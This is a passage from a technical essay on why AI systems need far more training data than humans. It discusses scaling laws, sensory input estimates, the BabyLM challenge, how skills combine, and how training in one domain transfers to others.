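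But a useful prior can be very short. In the earlier invoice example, knowing which kinds of rule are sensible cut the number of examples needed by a factor of 41, and an expectation that objects persist when hidden might not take many bits to encode. Knoche describes a related experiment in which Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a model first on grid patterns generated by simple random rules, then on language. The patterns contained no words or facts about the world. After training on about 160 million tokens of these patterns, the model learned language 1.4 to 1.6 times faster than one that started from scratch. It also did better than a model that had started with ten times as much ordinary web text. The gain is small compared with the gap between humans and AI, but it came from a program that would easily fit in a genome.

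Patel suggests that evolution did help, by finding good settings for learning and good loss functions, which determine what counts as an error or a success. Knoche considers a similar idea, that inborn drives such as curiosity direct people towards useful experience. As evidence, he cites Agent57, a system that beat the standard human score in all 57 games of an Atari benchmark with the help of rewards for reaching unfamiliar situations. This shows that curiosity can help a system succeed where other rewards are rare, but not that the system needed little practice.

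Knoche is more doubtful that the brain has a better rule for adjusting its connections. Researchers have proposed many biologically realistic alternatives to the standard method for training networks, but on current evidence none matches it on large models.

If evolution did give people better ways to learn, that would explain the gap, but people would still learn from fewer examples during their lives. AI developers would have to design a substitute or find one through an expensive search.

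### Whether the senses make up the difference

A child also learns from sight, sound and touch. The computer scientist Yann LeCun estimated that a four-year-old has taken in about 57 times as much visual data as a language model had text. Knoche revises his calculation to estimate how much data these senses add.

LeCun had assumed that each fibre of the optic nerve carries 10 bytes a second. Based on measurements of guinea-pig retinas, Knoche uses 10 bits. Each eye has about a million fibres, and Knoche assumes that the second eye adds only 20 percent, because both eyes see much the same scene. Over about 200 million waking seconds up to the age of 12, this gives

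$$10^6 \times 10 \times 1.2 \times (2 \times 10^8) = 2.4 \times 10^{15} \text{ bits}$$

At about 4 bits of information per token, 40 trillion tokens contain $1.6 \times 10^{14}$ bits, so the child has received about 15 times as much information through the eyes as the model has from text.

Most of that information probably helps little with learning. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, the writer Gwern Branwen points out that sensory input is extremely repetitive, as when someone sits in a room looking at a screen. At 4 bits per token, Knoche's estimate amounts to 3 million tokens every second. Patel instead estimates that all sensory input from birth to adulthood amounts to tens to hundreds of billions of tokens. If the total were 100 billion, a model trained on 40 trillion tokens would have received 400 times as much data as a person.

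Blind and deafblind people are a better test of how much sensory data matters. A commenter on Knoche's post roughly estimates that sight accounts for more than 99 percent of the data that reaches the brain. Yet people born blind are about as intelligent as sighted people, except on tasks that depend on sight. The commenter says the same of deafblind people. Patel adds that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words and still have full general intelligence. Branwen, however, says that deaf and blind people do much worse on language tasks, though their ability to reason about new problems often remains normal.

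This is strong evidence against the view that people are intelligent because they receive so much sensory data, but weaker evidence against the view that they need *some* contact with the physical world. A blind child can learn by touch that cups hold water and that objects fall, perhaps from only a tiny fraction of the data that sight would provide.

### Whether a bigger brain needs less data

Larger models generally need less text to reach a given loss, so the brain's size might explain part of the gap. Knoche compares the brain's 150 trillion synapses with the about 10 trillion parameters that one of the largest current models is rumoured to have. The number of parameters equivalent to one synapse is very uncertain.

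Patel argues that size could explain only a factor of about ten. The argument uses a formula that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022, known as the Chinchilla scaling law:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $L$ is the loss, $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. The constant $E$ is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the extra loss from a limited number of parameters, and the third is from limited data.

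The computation needed for training is roughly proportional to $N \times D$. A model is compute-optimal if no other way of dividing the same computation between parameters and data would give a lower loss. At that point, making the model 1 percent larger and the dataset 1 percent smaller leaves the loss unchanged. The second term falls by about $\alpha$ percent and the third rises by about $\beta$ percent, so

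$$\alpha\,\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} = \beta\,\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

The second term is therefore $\beta/\alpha$ times the third, and together they add up to $(1 + \beta/\alpha)\,B/D^{\beta}$. With unlimited parameters, the second term disappears. A smaller dataset $D'$ then gives the same loss if

$$\frac{B}{D'^{\,\beta}} = \left(1 + \frac{\beta}{\alpha}\right)\frac{B}{D^{\beta}} \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{D}{D'} = \left(1 + \frac{\beta}{\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

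With the original values, $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$, unlimited parameters would cut the data needed by a factor of about 8.5. Besiroglu and colleagues corrected the fit in 2024, and their values, $\alpha \approx 0.35$ and $\beta \approx 0.37$, give a factor of 7. Knoche estimates that the brain has a 15-fold advantage in size. Making a compute-optimal model 15 times larger would cut the data needed by a factor of only about 4.

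The possible saving is much greater for a small model trained on far more data than is compute-optimal. Kim, Kotha and colleagues note in *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) that developers who want cheap models now use up to 2,000 tokens per parameter, compared with about 20 under the Chinchilla rule. For a model with 100 times the optimal ratio, the same formula gives a factor of 160 to 200. Something similar may apply to the small networks in driverless cars. This matters little for Patel's main comparison, because a model with 5 trillion parameters and 100 trillion tokens is already at the recommended ratio.

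### How far the formula can be trusted

No one has tested this formula anywhere near the human case. A person with 150 trillion synapses who learns from 200 million words has 750,000 synapses per word. The models that Kim and colleagues trained had at most 7 parameters per token.

The formula also assumes that a model reads each text only once. Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* that repeated reading can make a model fit its training text too closely and then get worse at predicting new text. A newer version of the formula adds a penalty that grows with model size and the number of repetitions. With the usual training settings, a large model trained on a small dataset can therefore do worse than the original formula predicts.

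Kim and colleagues found exactly this when they trained models on 200 million tokens, about as much text as Patel's estimate for a person. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. They fixed the problem by increasing weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero during training and so discourages the model from fitting accidents of the data. The best setting for the larger models was more than 30 times the usual one. The loss then fell steadily as the models grew:

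$$L = 3.43 + \frac{0.05}{N^{1.02}}$$

In this formula, $N$ is in billions of parameters. At 1.4 billion, the loss is within about 0.04 of its limit. The 1.4-billion-parameter model matched a standard model trained on 2.09 times as much text, and an infinitely large model would raise that ratio only to 2.29.

These results come from only four model sizes, so extrapolating from them to something as large as a brain is also risky. They support Patel's claim that size alone cannot account for most of the gap. But they also show that the constants in a scaling law depend on the training method, so the Chinchilla constants do not limit what a different kind of learner could do with 200 million words. Patel makes much the same point when he says that people are on a different scaling curve. Branwen speculates that vastly larger networks, trained at very high learning rates on small and varied datasets,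 might learn in a more human way, but this is untested.

### Training on as much text as a person gets

Developers have had little reason to economise on text while the internet supplied so much of it. Recent work therefore asks how much better a model could do if data were scarce and computation plentiful. Besides stronger weight decay, Kim and colleagues used ensembles, in which several models train separately on the same text and their predictions are averaged. They estimated the best loss that each method could reach with unlimited computation:

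| Method, with 200 million tokens | Best loss | Data the standard method would need to match it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 3.75 | 1× |
| One very large model, stronger weight decay | 3.43 | 2.29× |
| Many very large models combined | 3.17 | 5.17× |

The last figure is an extrapolation. The best ensemble they actually trained, of five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, reached 3.75 times.

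They got a larger gain when they further trained an existing model on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight models trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6 percent on three mathematics tests, while a single model trained on the full 73 billion averaged 39.2 percent. Part of this advantage came from the ensemble's better settings, since the single model kept the default ones.

In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) went further with only 100 million tokens. They saved a copy of the model after every two passes through the text and used each copy to help teach the next. They then combined the copies, giving more weight to those that helped most on text the models had not trained on. After 960 passes in total, the combination performed as well as a standard model trained on about 12.9 times as much data. It still answered only 49 percent of a set of easy school science questions correctly.

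A commenter on Knoche's post objects that such methods are irrelevant to a comparison with people. A person going over a memory takes in nothing new at that moment, so the time spent on it is lost to new experience. The brain does replay some experiences, but nobody replays a whole childhood hundreds of times. Mandal and colleagues' models processed 96 billion tokens in their 960 passes, almost 500 times the number of words in Patel's estimate for a whole childhood.

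The BabyLM Challenge, an annual contest to train language models on about as much text as a child gets, is a stricter test. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) limits the training text to 100 million words in one main track and 10 million in the other. Since 2025 the rules have also limited the total number of words a model reads, counting repeats, to 1 billion in the larger track and 100 million in the smaller.

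The smaller track corresponds to the first few years of a child's life. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report in *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* that their own automated research system produced the leading entry as of early September 2026, which averaged 42.25 across nine measures. Some of the component scores are easier to interpret than the average. The ten listed entries chose the grammatical sentence from a pair 67 to 73 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50. On everyday physical knowledge they scored 36 to 41, where guessing would give 37.5. They scored 17 to 29 on working out where something is after a series of moves. In the 2025 version of that test, each question had five possible answers, so guessing would have given 20.

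Most small children can find a toy that they have just watched someone move. But they learn this by watching and handling things, which a model trained only on text cannot do. BabyLM has so far provided little evidence that adding images to the training data makes up for this. According to *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024), none of the entries that learned from both images and text beat the organisers' baselines. This could mean that images don't help much, or that nobody yet knows how to train such small models to use them.

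Children can also ask questions and choose what to pay attention to, which in theory could greatly reduce the data they need. Branwen doubts that this explains the gap, because children often choose badly and may watch the same video hundreds of times. The 2025 BabyLM challenge tested one form of interaction by letting a larger model correct or score a small model's writing. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* that some of these entries did well, but that scores were generally higher in the ordinary 100-million-word track. Presenting material in a deliberate order, such as from easy to hard, was the most popular approach, but new architectures and training objectives worked better.

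The organisers also found that models trained on this little text could not reliably learn tasks from examples in their input. Charpentier and colleagues cite earlier research in which the internal mechanisms for this appeared only after training on 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, or 12 to 25 times Patel's estimate for a person. This is probably the clearest difference between people and models given the same amount of text. A person who has heard 100 million words can follow a new instruction from one or two examples, whereas a BabyLM model has to be fine-tuned.

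### A comparison at equal life experience

Byrnes accepts that it is unfair to compare a teenager's driving practice with a fleet's total mileage. He instead imagines giving any existing general learning algorithm the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, with unlimited videos and books, followed by 30 hours of practice in a real car. He says that no known algorithm would then drive as well as a person. If one could, he argues, somebody would already have used it, because training it this way would be far easier than what Waymo and Tesla have done.

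Knoche gives about a 60 percent chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2, the system that learned Atari games from two hours of play, could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving experience. The larger version would need more than a thousand times the memory of Tesla's current in-car computer. Knoche concedes a good deal in this reply, since two years of driving at even one hour a day is 730 hours, 24 times what Byrnes allows. Knoche also agrees that some algorithmic ideas are still missing, especially for building a model of the world that carries over to new situations.

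They disagree mainly about how different the missing method will be from current ones. Byrnes expects an undiscovered form of model-based reinforcement learning, in which a system learns how the world works and uses that knowledge to plan. He has guessed that human-level AI could eventually train from scratch on something like a single gaming graphics card. Knoche expects a combination of known techniques, most of which save data by using more computation. Nobody has run Byrnes's experiment at full scale, but that doesn't prove it would fail. The known results from child-sized datasets support his view of current methods, since even the best of them fall well short of people.

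Marginal data, the data needed to learn one more skill, matters more for the long tail, and here Patel points to a gap that evolution and childhood cannot explain. Educated people don't need a hundred professors to learn another programming language, but AI developers hire at least hundreds of experts for each skill, even though the model has already read trillions of tokens.

This is also evidence of a large gap in marginal data, but it doesn't measure that gap. A company that sells a model to millions of customers needs it to handle unusual requests reliably, so it may hire hundreds of experts even if ten would be enough to bring the model to the level of a competent beginner. It is fairer to compare human learning with what a trained model can learn from an explanation and a few examples in its input.

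For learning from scratch, if greater size and better use of repeated text together account for a factor of 100, Patel's 50,000-fold to million-fold difference shrinks to roughly 500-fold to 10,000-fold. A factor of 100 is generous because the two overlap. Inherited learning mechanisms, the senses and the model's much wider knowledge must account for some of the remaining difference, but no experiment has yet separated their effects from those of a difference in the learning algorithm itself.

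## Whether distinct tasks are built from shared skills

Premise 4 of the long-tail argument is that too little carries over from common tasks to rare ones. How much can carry over depends on how far tasks share skills. A skill is a learned ability that one or more tasks use. If every task needs its own skill, a learner has to learn a million tasks separately. But if tasks are different combinations of a few thousand skills, a learner that has those skills may need little more for each new task. For example, paying an office's suppliers involves reading an invoice, converting a currency and applying an exception to a rule, and hundreds of other office tasks use the same skills.

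### Learning related tasks together

The computer scientist Jonathan Baxter worked out in the mid-1990s how much tasks can help one another. Baxter's *Learning Model Bias*, which went online in 2019, considers a neural network with two parts. One part, the representation, turns the raw input into useful features and serves every task. The other part is a set of output networks, one per task, that turn those features into answers. When the network learns $n$ related tasks at once, the number of examples it needs for each task is roughly

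$$m = a + \frac{b}{n}$$

Here $a$ is the number of examples a learner would need for each task if it already had the right representation. Finding that representation takes another $b$ examples, which can be spread across all $n$ tasks. A learner with only one task needs $a + b$ examples.

Suppose that $a$ is 20 and $b$ is 2,000. A task on its own takes 2,020 examples, each of a hundred related tasks takes 40, and each of a thousand takes 22. The fraction of examples saved, which is $t$ in the cost formula of the long-tail argument, is

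$$t = \frac{b}{a+b}\left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)$$

With many tasks, $t$ approaches 99 percent in this example. If $a$ and $b$ were equal, $t$ could never exceed 50 percent. No amount of related training reduces the number of examples below $a$.

In Baxter's analysis, $a$ grows with the number of weights in each output network and $b$ with the number in the shared representation. Learning $n$ tasks together cuts the examples needed per task almost $n$-fold if nearly all the weights are shared, but hardly at all if nearly all of them belong to individual tasks.

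A small experiment by Baxter shows why variety in training tasks matters. He trained networks on rules that depended only on the number of ones in a string of ten digits. A network trained on 131 examples of a single rule learned it perfectly, but its representation did not distinguish strings with two, three and four ones, because that rule never required it to. A network trained on 13 rules, with 31 examples of each, distinguished every number of ones.

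In Baxter's longer treatment, *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (2011), tasks are drawn at random from an "environment" and are "related" if a single representation suits them all. Recognising different handwritten characters is a clear example, since straightening tilted writing helps with every character. Baxter and a colleague trained a measure of similarity on 400 Japanese characters and then used it, unchanged, to learn 2,600 others. By this standard, two tasks in different industries may be more closely related than two in the same office.

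The guarantee for new tasks covers only tasks from the same environment, and only on average. A learner trained on common tasks could therefore do badly on a rare one that needs different features. The theorem also requires a very large number of training tasks, although Baxter's experiment needed far fewer.

### Learning skills in order of frequency

Baxter's result shows what sharing is worth but not how many separate things there are to learn. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that a network's knowledge comes in discrete units, which they call quanta. Each is a fact, a procedure or a basic skill that the network either has or lacks. They suppose that networks learn the most frequently useful quanta first, and that the $k$th quantum is useful with a frequency of

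$$p_k \propto k^{-(1+\alpha)}$$

From this they derive a smooth learning curve:

1. Lacking a quantum adds a fixed amount to the loss wherever that quantum is needed. A network with the first $n$ quanta still pays for all the others, so its avoidable loss is proportional to $\sum_{k>n} p_k$, which is approximately proportional to $n^{-\alpha}$.
2. A network needs some number of examples, $\tau$, to learn a quantum. A dataset of $D$ examples contains about $D\,p_k$ that use quantum $k$, so the last quantum the network learns satisfies $D\,p_n = \tau$.
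3. Solving for $n$ gives $n \propto (D/\tau)^{1/(1+\alpha)}$.
4. The avoidable loss is therefore proportional to $D^{-\alpha/(1+\alpha)}$, the same power law as in Novikov's model.

Each quantum arrives suddenly, but there are so many that the total loss falls smoothly.

From six language models of increasing size, Michaud and colleagues estimated $\alpha$ at about 0.083. Provided the network has room for them, ten times as much data then buys

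$$10^{1/1.083} \approx 8.4$$

times as many skills. Yet the avoidable loss falls by only about 16 percent, because the new skills are rarely useful. Halving it would take about 8,500 times as much data. For someone interested in rare tasks, this is fairly encouraging, since a small improvement in the average can conceal a great many new skills.

Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks, whose frequencies followed a power law. In each subtask, the network had to determine whether a particular three of 100 digits contained an odd number of ones. Small networks learned each subtask abruptly, roughly in order from the most common to the rarest, while the average loss fell smoothly. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024) later predicted when a small network would acquire each skill in this problem. But the problem was designed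 to consist of separate skills, so these results show only that the mechanism can work.

The evidence from real language is weaker. Predictions of most tokens improved gradually over several model sizes, so if quanta exist, most predictions must use more than one. Michaud and colleagues also grouped 10,000 predictions by which of the model's weights they depended on. Some groups made sense, such as one for continuing a numbered sequence. Group sizes fell as about $1/\text{rank}^{1.24}$, whereas the theory implied an exponent of 1.08. Michaud and colleagues put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the two values are compatible. But if the exponent is 1.24, a model would learn only 6.4 times as many skills from ten times the data.

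Later work has found other problems. According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the model predicts well how loss falls as networks grow but usually underestimates how fast it falls during training. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) objects that the model treats skills as independent and that the quanta that researchers find often match no recognisable skill. Michaud had also named the independence assumption as a weakness. *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025), which he wrote with others, found that networks trained on an artificial task sometimes needed broad data to learn a narrow skill, because the narrow skill built on simpler ones. When skills depend on one another, training only on a narrow task is a poor way to learn it.

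In the basic quantization model, nothing transfers from one quantum to another, but this doesn't establish premise 4, because different tasks can share quanta. Converting currency may be a rare part of any one job, yet a model gets examples of it from travel guides, company accounts and textbooks. A rare task can consist entirely of common quanta. Rare quanta are a harder problem, and repeating the training data may not solve it. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), which extends the theory to limited data, assumes that further passes over the same text create no new rare skills.

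### Trillions of combinations

There are about 8.25 trillion ways to choose five skills from a list of 1,000. Forty trillion tokens of text, cut into passages of 100 tokens, make 400 billion passages. Even if every passage used a different set of five skills, the text would contain less than 5 percent of the possible sets. A model trained on that text that can handle most of these sets must therefore be combining skills in ways that were not in its training text.

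In principle, training on a tiny fraction of tasks could be enough to learn them all. *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure* (2025) considers tasks with $T$ steps and $D$ possible operations at each step, which makes $D^T$ tasks in all. It proves that there is a learner that can generalise to all of them after training on about $D\ln(100\,DT)$ tasks chosen at random. With 1,000 operations and five steps, that is about 13,100 tasks out of a quadrillion. So few are needed because the learner only has to see each operation at each step, and the probability that $n$ random tasks never include a particular operation at a given step is at most $e^{-n/D}$. However, the theorem assumes that the learner can work out from examples which operations a task uses, and it does not show that current AI models learn this way.

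Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, give a reason to expect something similar from ordinary language models. They treat language as a collection of passages that each require $k$ skills, picked at random from a long list. To understand a sentence about councillors who refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" fear violence, a reader needs grammar, a grasp of cause and effect, and some knowledge of protests. Competence at a skill is the share of passages requiring it that the model understands, and competence at a pair of skills is the same share for passages requiring both. For pairs, the argument runs as follows:

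1. Suppose a model misunderstands a fraction $\theta$ of passages. Because passages mix skills at random, these failures cannot pile up on too many skills at once, which guarantees some minimum competence at most skills.
2. A larger model with half the avoidable loss misunderstands at most about $\theta/2$.
3. Join the passages at random in twos, and count a joined passage as a failure if the model misunderstands either half. The failure rate is again at most $\theta$.
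4. A joined passage requires $2k$ random skills, or $k$ random pairs. The calculation in step 1 now applies to pairs instead of single skills.

The larger model is therefore guaranteed to be as competent on most pairs of skills as the smaller one was on most single skills. Under the scaling law Arora and Goyal use, halving the avoidable loss takes roughly ten times as many parameters and ten times as much data. A second increase of that size extends the guarantee to sets of four skills.

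The theory assumes much of this conclusion. It assumes that loss on new text keeps falling, and it does not explain how a network combines skills. It also applies only to text like the training text, with skills mixed at random. A rare job might need two skills that writers almost never use together, and a guarantee about most pairs would provide little assurance about that one.

### Testing for new combinations

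Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Skill-Mix*, turned the idea into a test. They listed 101 language skills, such as metaphor and red herring, and 100 fairly uncommon topics, such as sewing and duelling. The test picks a topic and $k$ skills at random, and the model has to write a few sentences on the topic that show all the skills. With five skills there are about 7.9 billion possible questions. The researchers took more than seven minutes on average to answer a question with four skills.

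Most models in 2023 struggled to combine even three skills, while GPT-4 did reasonably well with five. Yu and colleagues used the frequency of the skills and topics in ordinary text to estimate that at least a third of GPT-4's correct five-skill answers used a combination absent from its training data. This is good evidence that a model can go beyond the combinations it has seen. But the task is forgiving, because the model receives a definition and an example of every skill, and a slightly clumsy metaphor does not ruin the rest of the answer, whereas a currency error makes the whole payment wrong.

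A more recent test comes closer to real work. For *Toward Skill-Native LLMs* (2026), He, Yang and colleagues built tasks of two to ten steps from 558 skills in nine fields. Each step needs a skill from a different field than the one before and depends on the previous answer, as when a calculation determines a schedule. They compared these with questions that used one skill throughout. The table shows average accuracy over five fields:

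| Model | One skill throughout | Skills from different fields |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.7% | 76.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75.0% | 70.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 72.8% | 68.2% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 29.9% | 19.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.4% | 15.8% |

The three strongest models, which newer ones have since overtaken, lost only about 4 to 5 points. Weaker models lost much more in proportion. The most common mistake was to keep using the previous step's skill when the next step needed a different one. An instruction-tuned version of the smallest model in the table improved from 34.4 to 68.4 percent on the benchmark after reinforcement learning that also rewarded it for naming the right skill at each step.

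### Whether practising the parts is enough

In experiments from December 2025, Cheng, Yin and colleagues (*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*) studied two component skills separately from the task that combines them. They invented thousands of biographies, so that no model could have read them before. A 1.5-billion-parameter model had to learn to recall facts it had memorised in training and to find new facts in a text it was given. The combined task needed both skills. For example, the model might be asked for the occupation of the business partner of a newspaper's new chief editor. It might read in the text who the editor is, then recall who the partner is.

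They first trained models only by imitation of worked answers, and tested them on combined questions of increasing novelty:

| Training by imitation | Familiar chains of relations | New chains of familiar relations | Chains with a relation absent from training questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component skills only | 35% | 28% | 24% |
| 180,919 combined questions | 90% | 76% | 18% |

Knowing the parts was not enough. But a model trained on the whole task by imitation mostly learned particular chains, and it did worse than the component-trained model when a relation was new.

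The best method was to teach the components by imitation and then practise the combined task by reinforcement learning. With 12,800 combined questions, 7 percent of the full set, a model trained this way matched the average accuracy of the one trained on all 180,919. As few as 50 combined questions produced a clear improvement. When Cheng and colleagues left out either component, reinforcement learning helped much less.

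The 7 percent figure leaves out the 90,682 examples used to learn the components. Including them brings the total to about 103,000, or 57 percent of the full set, and reinforcement learning also makes several attempts at each question. The reduction in examples for one combined task is modest, and it becomes large only if many tasks use the same components, as with Baxter's $b/n$.

An experiment in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, September 2026) seems at first to point the other way. It used exercises in organising data. One copy of a model practised single operations, such as inserting an item into a list, while another trained for the same number of steps on sequences of operations, each applied to the result of the last. Practising single operations improved performance little or not at all on sequences that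 mixed insertions with deletions, whereas practising sequences improved performance on both single operations and these mixed sequences.

The gap was widest when a problem split into branches whose results the model later had to merge. All the models were nearly perfect at the individual steps. As problems grew, however, the accuracy of the model trained only on those steps soon fell to almost zero, and even the model trained on whole problems got much worse. *ATOM-Bench* (2026) found a similar gap in robotics, where one leading control model scored 83 percent on individual movements but completed 16 percent of unfamiliar tasks that combined them.

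These results are compatible with those of Cheng and colleagues, whose model also did poorly until it had practised some combined questions. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) finds that models must meet a skill inside combinations before they can use it in deeper ones. In one of its experiments, simple combinations helped more than complicated ones. So a model needs to practise some combinations of skills, but not all of them. If it needed them all, learning the 8 trillion sets of five skills would be as infeasible as learning 8 trillion separate tasks.

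### Combinations that stay hard

Some ways of combining skills are harder to learn than others. In experiments also reported in December 2025, Park and colleagues used number puzzles from a game called Countdown. The puzzles always use the same four arithmetic operations, so any difference in difficulty must come from which operations a solution uses and how it arranges them.

One solution for the numbers 8, 8, 3 and 3 and the target 24 is

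$$8 \div (3 - 8 \div 3) = 24$$

Park and colleagues call the need to choose the first division before working out the divisor a lookahead bottleneck. The table compares the share of correct answers for models of three sizes, on four-number puzzles in which a division joins the two main parts:

| Structure | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two numbers on each side | 88% | 85% | 91% |
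| Three numbers before the division sign | 77% | 77% | 83% |
| Three numbers after it | 61% | 76% | 80% |

The structures kept the same order of difficulty in five-number puzzles. Models soon produced most of the possible five-number structures at least once, but they took much longer to use them reliably.

Park and colleagues also examined a model that writes computer-checked mathematical proofs. Proofs with the harder part last made up 35 percent of its training examples, but 29 percent of the proofs it wrote after reinforcement learning. On new problems, 13 percent of its proofs had that form, compared with about a third of the reference proofs. The model may have found other good proofs, so this shows a preference and doesn't mean that it can't write proofs with the harder part last.

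Lookahead is probably not a permanent barrier. In the largest model, the penalty for putting the longer part last had shrunk to 3 points for division and disappeared for subtraction. The order of difficulty also changed when Park and colleagues trained a model by imitation, so it depends partly on the training method. The small number of such structures matters more for the long tail. Planning ahead, merging branches and switching skills come up in many tasks, so a developer can spread the effort of teaching them across all those tasks.

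### Two kinds of rare task

A task can be rare because it combines familiar skills in an unusual way, or because it depends on a fact or procedure the learner has never seen. Combining known skills can be enough for the first kind of task, but it cannot supply the missing fact or procedure in the second. However well a model reads invoices and applies exceptions, it cannot deduce that one supplier bills in the wrong currency every March.

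Cheng and colleagues found a small example of this difference. Before the model practised questions that combined skills, 86 percent of its errors came from steps that required it to use the text it was given, and it typically went wrong early in the chain. Afterwards, when it could combine its skills, 70 percent of the remaining errors came from failures to recall a memorised fact, usually near the end of the chain.

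The second kind of task could account for most of the cost even if it is much less common. Suppose that 90 percent of the rare tasks in the earlier 5-billion-dollar example are new combinations that need five examples each, and the other 10 percent still need 1,000 each. The total cost then falls to about 520 million dollars, and the unfamiliar tasks make up 96 percent of it.

An isolated unfamiliar fact, however, may take only one example to learn, as in Feldman's theorem, or one sentence from a colleague. Many examples are needed for procedures that nobody has written down and that people learn by doing.

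Nobody has measured how much rare work is of each kind, and it may be hard to tell from a job description. For Patel's biologist, deciding whether a dot is a macrophage might take ordinary image recognition plus one fact about how the laboratory prepares its slides. Or it might depend on a visual distinction that no model has learned, and then someone would have to collect and label the slides.

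## How far training in one domain carries over to others

Shared skills make transfer possible, but premise 4 of the long-tail argument depends on how much real models gain from it. The most useful measurement would be the share of examples that earlier training saves, which is $t$ in the cost formula. Most researchers instead train a model in one domain and check whether its scores rise in another.

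### Examples saved by pretraining

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, did count examples. They trained models to predict code in the programming language Python. Some models started from random weights, and others had first learned from ordinary text. For each pretrained model, they worked out how much additional Python a model of the same size would have needed to do as well from scratch. They called this the effective data transferred, $D_T$, and found that when Python was scarce it roughly followed

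$$D_T = k\,D_F^{\,\alpha}\,N^{\beta}$$

Here $D_F$ is the number of characters of Python that the pretrained model trained on, and $N$ is its number of parameters. For pretraining on text, $k$ is 19,000, $\alpha$ is 0.18 and $\beta$ is 0.38.

For a model with 40 million parameters and 300,000 characters of Python, about the length of a short novel, the formula gives

$$D_T = 19{,}000 \times 300{,}000^{0.18} \times 40{,}000{,}000^{0.38} \approx 142 \text{ million characters}$$

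Training on text was therefore equivalent to training on about 475 times as much Python as the model received, and $t$ is 99.8 percent. The measured ratio for this model was higher, at roughly 1,000.

The ratio falls as the amount of Python grows, to about 72 with 3 million characters. Making the model ten times larger, with the same pretraining, multiplies $D_T$ by 2.4. Replacing half of the pretraining text with code in other programming languages nearly quadruples $D_T$ in the 300,000-character example. But when Python was abundant, small pretrained models did worse than models trained from scratch, an effect Hernandez and colleagues called "ossification".

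These results look very bad for premise 4, but they cover one target, and a fairly easy one, since Python programs contain a good deal of English. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) proposes a formula that allows for targets further from the pretraining data:

$$L = \left(A\,p^{-\alpha} + G\right) f^{-\beta} + E$$

The loss on the new task, $L$, depends on the amount of pretraining data $p$ and the amount of task data $f$. The exponents are separate from those in the earlier formula, and $E$ is the loss that no training can remove. With unlimited pretraining, $A\,p^{-\alpha}$ falls to zero, but the transfer gap $G$ remains, and only examples of the task itself reduce the loss further. A rare task with a large $G$ therefore still takes many examples to learn, however much general text the model was trained on.

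### Training in mathematics and testing elsewhere

Pretraining covers nearly everything people write about, so training on a single subject is a stricter test of carryover. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of a pretrained model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on mathematics problems alone. They trained one copy with reinforcement learning and the other to imitate a stronger model's solutions.

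| Test | Before | After reinforcement learning | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest mathematics | 13.0% | 55.7% | 52.0% |
| Graduate-level science | 42.6% | 57.7% | 55.9% |
| Programming | 29.7% | 40.6% | 21.9% |
| Planning | 10.7% | 65.4% | 68.6% |
| Following instructions | 69.2% | 70.0% | 42.3% |
| Answering questions in conversation | 10.0% | 28.2% | 1.7% |

In the experiment, the copy of the model that practised improved on all twelve tests, while the copy that imitated got better at mathematics, science and planning but much worse at several ordinary tasks. Huan and colleagues found a similar difference among more than 20 published models, so transfer depends on the training method as well as the subject.

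It also depends on the target. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, gave a smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Base, 5,000 problems from one of four domains. The logic problems were about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. The table shows the gains in percentage points:

| Trained on | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
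| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

Practising knights and knaves improved mathematics almost as much as practising mathematics did. Nothing except logic training made the model good at logic.

*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern across six domains, using models of 7 and 32 billion parameters. The models improved at mathematics, programming and science after training in other domains, especially on easier tests. To improve at logic, reading tables or predicting what a program will do, they mostly needed training in that same domain. On logic puzzles that ask who lives in which house, three published 7-billion-parameter models trained on mathematics or general academic questions scored 1 percent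 or less, while one trained on all six domains scored 39 percent. Cheng and colleagues suggest that pretraining had already covered mathematics, code and science thoroughly, so practice in almost any domain could bring out those abilities.

### How much of the gain is real transfer

Some of these gains have little to do with reasoning. The science test that Yang and colleagues used has four answer choices per question, so guessing would score 25 percent. The untrained model scored 8 to 11 percent, probably because it often failed to answer in the required form. Mathematics training raised its score to 19.6 percent, a gain of 9 points but still worse than guessing.

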